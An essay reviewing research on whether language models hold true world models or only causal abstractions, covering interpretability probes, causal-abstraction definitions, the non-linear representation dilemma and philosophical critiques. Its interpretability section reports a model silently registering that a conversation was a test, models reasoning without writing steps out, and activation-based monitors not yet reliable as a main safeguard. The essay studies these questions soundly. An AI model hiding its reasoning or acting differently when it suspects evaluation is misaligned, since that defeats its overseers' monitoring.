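Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, compared pretrained and post-trained models. They described the rules of invented languages to the models without examples. They chose rules for which the correct output would be unlikely in ordinary text, so a model that followed only familiar word patterns should fail. They collected 50 answers per rule from each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning, OLMo, and a version of Llama with no post-training. For most rules, most of the models shifted towards the correct output, though Llama's shifts were weaker. Some models translated difficult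 sentences exactly.

Post-training may not explain this difference, because the models also differ in size, design and training data, and Zimmerman and colleagues say they didn't choose them for a controlled comparison. The result for Llama is more useful because it suggests that next-token prediction can produce some ability to follow a rule against the usual statistics of text, even without post-training. But following a rule in a prompt is different from having an accurate model of the world. To find out what rewarding correct answers adds, researchers would need to apply the same probes and interventions to one model before and after that training, and to a control given as much extra training without the rewards.

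### How far researchers can read current models

Probes like those for latitude find only quantities that a researcher has thought to look for. Newer methods try to read activations without a list of possible answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary English and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured much of what the activation contained.

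Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that Claude took the conversation to be a test, although it didn't say so. Whether a conversation is a test is a fact about the process that produced the text, and post-trained models evidently sometimes represent it without stating it. The method's training rewards descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

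In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a simpler tool that applies a single linear map at each layer to show which concepts the model represents there. In their tests, it picked up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did.

Such tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to fully explain how networks work, which has proved difficult, to developing methods that can help with safety soon. One of the more promising methods is translating activations into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable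 enough to be the main safeguard. Researchers can therefore often tell what a current model is representing at a given moment, but they can't yet lay out its whole model of the world and compare it with the real one. For the network trained on taxi routes, by contrast, Vafa and colleagues could draw the map of Manhattan its routes implied, and Beckmann and colleagues could check its activations against the real streets.

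## Whether a causal abstraction can itself be true

A street map leaves out parked cars, traffic lights and the slope of the road, and nobody calls it false for that. Asking whether language models learn true world models or *only* causal abstractions seems to imply that such omissions are a defect. Whether they are depends on whether a model can leave things out and still be right about everything it covers.

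### When a coarse model is exact

Suppose two pumps fill two tanks. Pump 1 sends 0.7 of each litre to tank 1 and 0.3 to tank 2. Pump 2 sends 0.2 of each litre to tank 1 and 0.8 to tank 2. A coarse model keeps only the total pumped and the total the tanks gain, and sets them equal.

Rubenstein and colleagues proved that mergers of this kind are exact under one condition. Let Xⱼ be the water from pump j, aᵢⱼ the share of it that reaches tank i, and Vᵢ any other water that enters tank i:

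Yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼXⱼ + Vᵢ

If each pump's shares add up to the same number a, the total gained is a times the total pumped, plus the other water. Here a is 1. If pump 2 leaks half its water, its shares add up to only 0.5 and the condition fails:

| Pump 1, pump 2 (litres) | Total pumped | Total gained, no leak | Total gained, pump 2 leaking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

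Pumping in four litres has no single effect on the total when there is a leak, just as total cholesterol has no single effect on the heart. Without the leak, it is true that pumping in four litres adds four litres to the tanks. The coarse model is incomplete because it can't predict the level in tank 1, but it is still true.

The same model is also veridical if we describe the world by its totals, because it then merges no states. It is an abstraction only relative to a description that lists each pump and tank. Rubenstein and colleagues' definition allows a translation that changes nothing, so a complete model counts as an abstraction of itself. A model can be both veridical, which requires that it merge no states at the chosen level of description, and a causal abstraction, which requires that it give correct results for interventions at its own level.

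Rubenstein and colleagues also proved that an exact abstraction of an exact abstraction is itself exact. So if writers have an exact coarse picture of the world, and a network has an exact coarse picture of the writers' picture, then the network's picture is an exact abstraction of the world. This supports the version of the abstraction view in which networks reproduce the compressed picture that human writers already have. But if the writers' picture is wrong, the result no longer guarantees that the network's picture is exact.

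### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern argue that the test in Rubenstein and colleagues' definition is too easy to pass. For example, suppose an electrician tossed a fair coin to decide whether a lamp would light with its switch up or with it down. Flipping the switch always turns the lamp on or off. But if we don't know how the coin landed, the probability that the lamp is lit is 1/2 whichever way we set the switch. A model in which the lamp ignores the switch and depends only on a separate coin toss gives the same probabilities, so it passes. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a coarse model still passes after a causal relationship is removed from it.

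Beckers and Halpern first repair the definition by requiring the models to match whatever the probabilities of the hidden influences. If the electrician's coin always lands heads, the lamp follows the switch and the rival model fails. The looser definition also lets a researcher choose which coarse intervention corresponds to which detailed one, and this choice can hide real differences. Beckers and Halpern remove that choice by having the translation of states determine which interventions correspond.

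Their "strong abstraction" must also be right about every intervention on the coarse variables, not just a convenient subset. In a "constructive abstraction", which they expect to be the most useful kind, each coarse variable also summarises a separate group of detailed variables, as the totals do for the pumps and the tanks.

These definitions leave room for a true abstraction, but they don't imply that prediction produces one, as the example of rain and sprinklers showed.

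### Matches between networks and algorithms

Researchers have to work out what a network's model is before they can compare it with the world, and a free choice of translation causes more trouble at this step. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual method. Researchers recode a layer's activations with a reversible function, assign parts of the new code to the variables of a proposed algorithm, and swap those parts between runs. If the outputs change as they would under the algorithm, the researchers conclude that the network implements it.

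Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves that task, if the recoding can be arbitrarily complex and four other assumptions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must keep all the information about the input, every layer must be able to lead to any output, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, a complicated enough recoding can determine the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would have computed, and store the result in a separate slot. When a researcher changes the stored value, the recoding can convert the change into activations that produce the required output. The recoding then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

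In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem and found matches in networks that could not do the task. The networks had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then picks the other person. Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights by using a complicated recoding. When the recoding was linear, the match became close only as the model learned the task during training.

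This doesn't undermine the best experiments on board games and taxi routes, in which simple edits to the activations changed the networks' moves as predicted. But a rule that allows only linear recodings would miss some real structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's place in the sequence. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a recoding to allow.

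Geiger and colleagues connect the problem to an older one in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive account of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program. The problem arises even when the recoding is simple. In one example, an algorithm checks whether the inputs in each of two pairs match, then checks whether the two answers agree. A small circuit computes the answer for the first pair and the final answer, but never the answer for the second pair. Since that answer can be calculated from the other two, a reversible recoding turns the circuit into the algorithm.

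Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this an implementation if the aim is only to control the circuit. If the aim is to predict what a system will do in new cases, they would accept only a recoding that also works in those cases. For example, a child who compares pairs in the general way should succeed with arrows after learning with shapes and faces. Sutter and colleagues tested a recoding on names that were not used to fit it, and it failed, so this restriction does rule out some recodings.

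### Rival definitions of a world model

The definition by Li and colleagues, in which a world model is a copy that preserves structure, deals with cheap matches by limiting the translation at both ends:

φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

Here w is the state of the world, α turns it into the network's input, f is the network's early layers, and g maps the activations to the model's state. φ maps w directly to the simplified state, such as a position on a floor plan. Applying α, f and g in turn must give the same result as applying φ.

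If g could be any function of the activations, we could define φ as whatever g outputs, and the two would always match. Li and colleagues therefore require g to be simple, for example linear, and φ to be something a person can describe. This excludes the most contrived matches, but what counts as simple or describable is still a matter of judgement.

Their check that the world model is not already in the input is stricter than it looks. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that a short series of readings of one quantity usually determines the whole state of the system that produced them. For a swinging pendulum, whose state is its angle and speed, five successive readings of the angle are normally enough. Finding the speed in a network that has received those readings therefore shows little about what the network has learned.

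Li and colleagues also distinguish world models by how much of the output they explain. A causally complete one determines everything the network does. A partial one affects some aspect of the output, as the sentiment neuron affected the mood of a review but not its exact wording. A local one works only for some kinds of input. Li and colleagues suspect local world models are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

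Other definitions lead to different conclusions about the same network. The taxi network trained on random walks has a world model by Li and colleagues' definition, but falls short on the behavioural tests that Vafa's team applied.

Some cognitive scientists require a world model to be a probabilistic model of what causes what. Li and colleagues use a much looser definition, under which even a static map can qualify. A causal abstraction has to predict the effects of interventions correctly, so a network could have a world model in their sense and still lack a causal abstraction. Under that definition, the word "only" in the question is misplaced, because a causal abstraction is the more demanding of the two.

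### Whether the network uses the match

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match in structure counts as representation only if the system exploits it. The internal relations must affect later processing, and the system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented. A match alone is never enough. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids.

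An experiment by Merullo and colleagues gives some evidence for the first condition. They found that language models get from a country to its capital by adding roughly the same vector each time. When they added the vector from a question about Poland during a question about China, the model became more likely to answer "Beijing". The edit had no effect in 37% of cases.

The second condition depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard and most still write "Warsaw". A network that answers "Warsaw" predicts the next word correctly even though it is wrong about the capital. Williams thinks training determines which standard applies. Pretraining rewards the likely word, whereas further training on people's ratings rewards answers partly for being true.

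The Kraków example also shows a weakness in that answer. Raters who haven't heard the news would reward "Warsaw" too, so training on ratings makes success depend on what the raters believe.

Even a network trained only on prediction could use a match between its activations and the world to predict the likely word. Williams proposes testing this with countries that text pairs more often with a famous city than with the capital, as it may pair Australia with Sydney. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

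Chen and colleagues found that pushing a model's activations away from a city's true coordinates made it worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. They didn't run the same test with word statistics, so the experiment can't show whether models use the activations' match with the coordinates or their match with word statistics.

### Models of the corpus

A network could use its internal structure and still work nothing like the people who wrote its training text. Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, argues that language models capture the corpus of text but not the human abilities behind it. This matters for the recovery view because writers' minds are part of the process that produced the text.

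Klein's argument starts with how a network structures the information it stores. He holds that cognitive science has shown that people process language with branching structures such as trees. But in an autoregressive transformer, later words can't change what the network computed at earlier ones. "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant" begin with the same words, but "fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second. The network can't revise its representation at "fish" after reading the rest, so Klein concludes that it probably processes text as a list.

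He suggests that a transformer instead imitates an automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads. The network need not go through the machine's steps one by one. For example, if a machine enters state A whenever it reads 0 and state B whenever it reads 1, a network can work out all the machine's states at once by replacing each 0 with A and each 1 with B. Researchers have found similar shortcuts for many automata that are more complicated. Many automata could produce the same finite texts, so the one a network imitates need not resemble a human mind.

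Klein archived the paper as a draft he was not entirely happy with, though he stands by its general argument. He concedes that a network could avoid the restriction by storing the whole structure again at each later position, but calls this "a tall order". Othello-GPT does something similar, since its activations after each move contain the whole board.

A model of a corpus can also be a model of the world. If the corpus consists of Othello games, the smallest automaton that produces it has states that are essentially positions on the board. Klein accepts that language models represent the world, so his argument counts much more against the claim that they recover how writers think than against the claim that they recover what writers describe.

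### Having a model and understanding

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, use cases from the philosophy of science to argue that even a good world model falls short of human understanding. In a mathematical proof, for example, checking that every step follows is different from understanding why the proof works. They think a world model, which they take to consist of states and the transitions between them, captures the checking but not the understanding.

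A reviewer for the conference that accepted the paper called the argument circular because it defines world models too narrowly to include the missing knowledge. Gupta and Pruthi replied that without a fixed level of abstraction, anyone could redescribe any ability as a world model, making the idea impossible to refute. Sutter and colleagues' theorem makes that worry precise, but the remedy is to test richer models properly rather than rule them out. For example, a claim that a network represents why a proof works should predict which changes to the proof the network will classify as harmless, and simple edits to the network's activations should change those classifications.

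In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) accepts that the network has a rich model and uses it well, but questions what else this shows. Imagine two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both then receive reports on all 15 possible connections between six places in a new town. One draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No question about the old map, however difficult, could have revealed this difference. Similarly, Wu argues, the edits to Othello-GPT show that it uses a model of the board, but not that it could work out the rules of another game from examples.

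Wu's distinction is sound, but some networks can make maps as well as use them. Baumgartner and colleagues' network made one for each new grid. Testing whether a network can make maps requires a different experiment from testing whether its existing map is true.

### Truth about what, and at which level

The claim that a network has a true world model is incomplete until we specify what the model is about. A network's map of cities could match the Earth, the statistics of text or the beliefs of writers. Where these agree, as they do for most well-known places, no test can show which one the map matches. Testing is useful where they differ, such as on a capital that few people write about.

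The claim also needs a level of abstraction, meaning a list of states and interventions, and a test the network could fail. For the random-walk taxi network, the states might be intersections, the interventions changes to the taxi's position, and the test whether simple edits produce the right turns. By that standard, the network's model is largely true, although it omits traffic lights.

Researchers need to choose the level of abstraction before they see the results, because anyone who can coarsen the description after a failure can always turn it into a success. In the extreme case, a model with a single state that never changes is an exact abstraction of anything, because it makes no predictions that could be wrong. Less extremely, a network that confuses two street corners still has a perfect model of which turns are legal, if both corners allow the same ones. Whether that is good enough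 depends on the model's use. It would be enough for choosing a taxi's next legal turn, but not for planning a route to the passenger's home.
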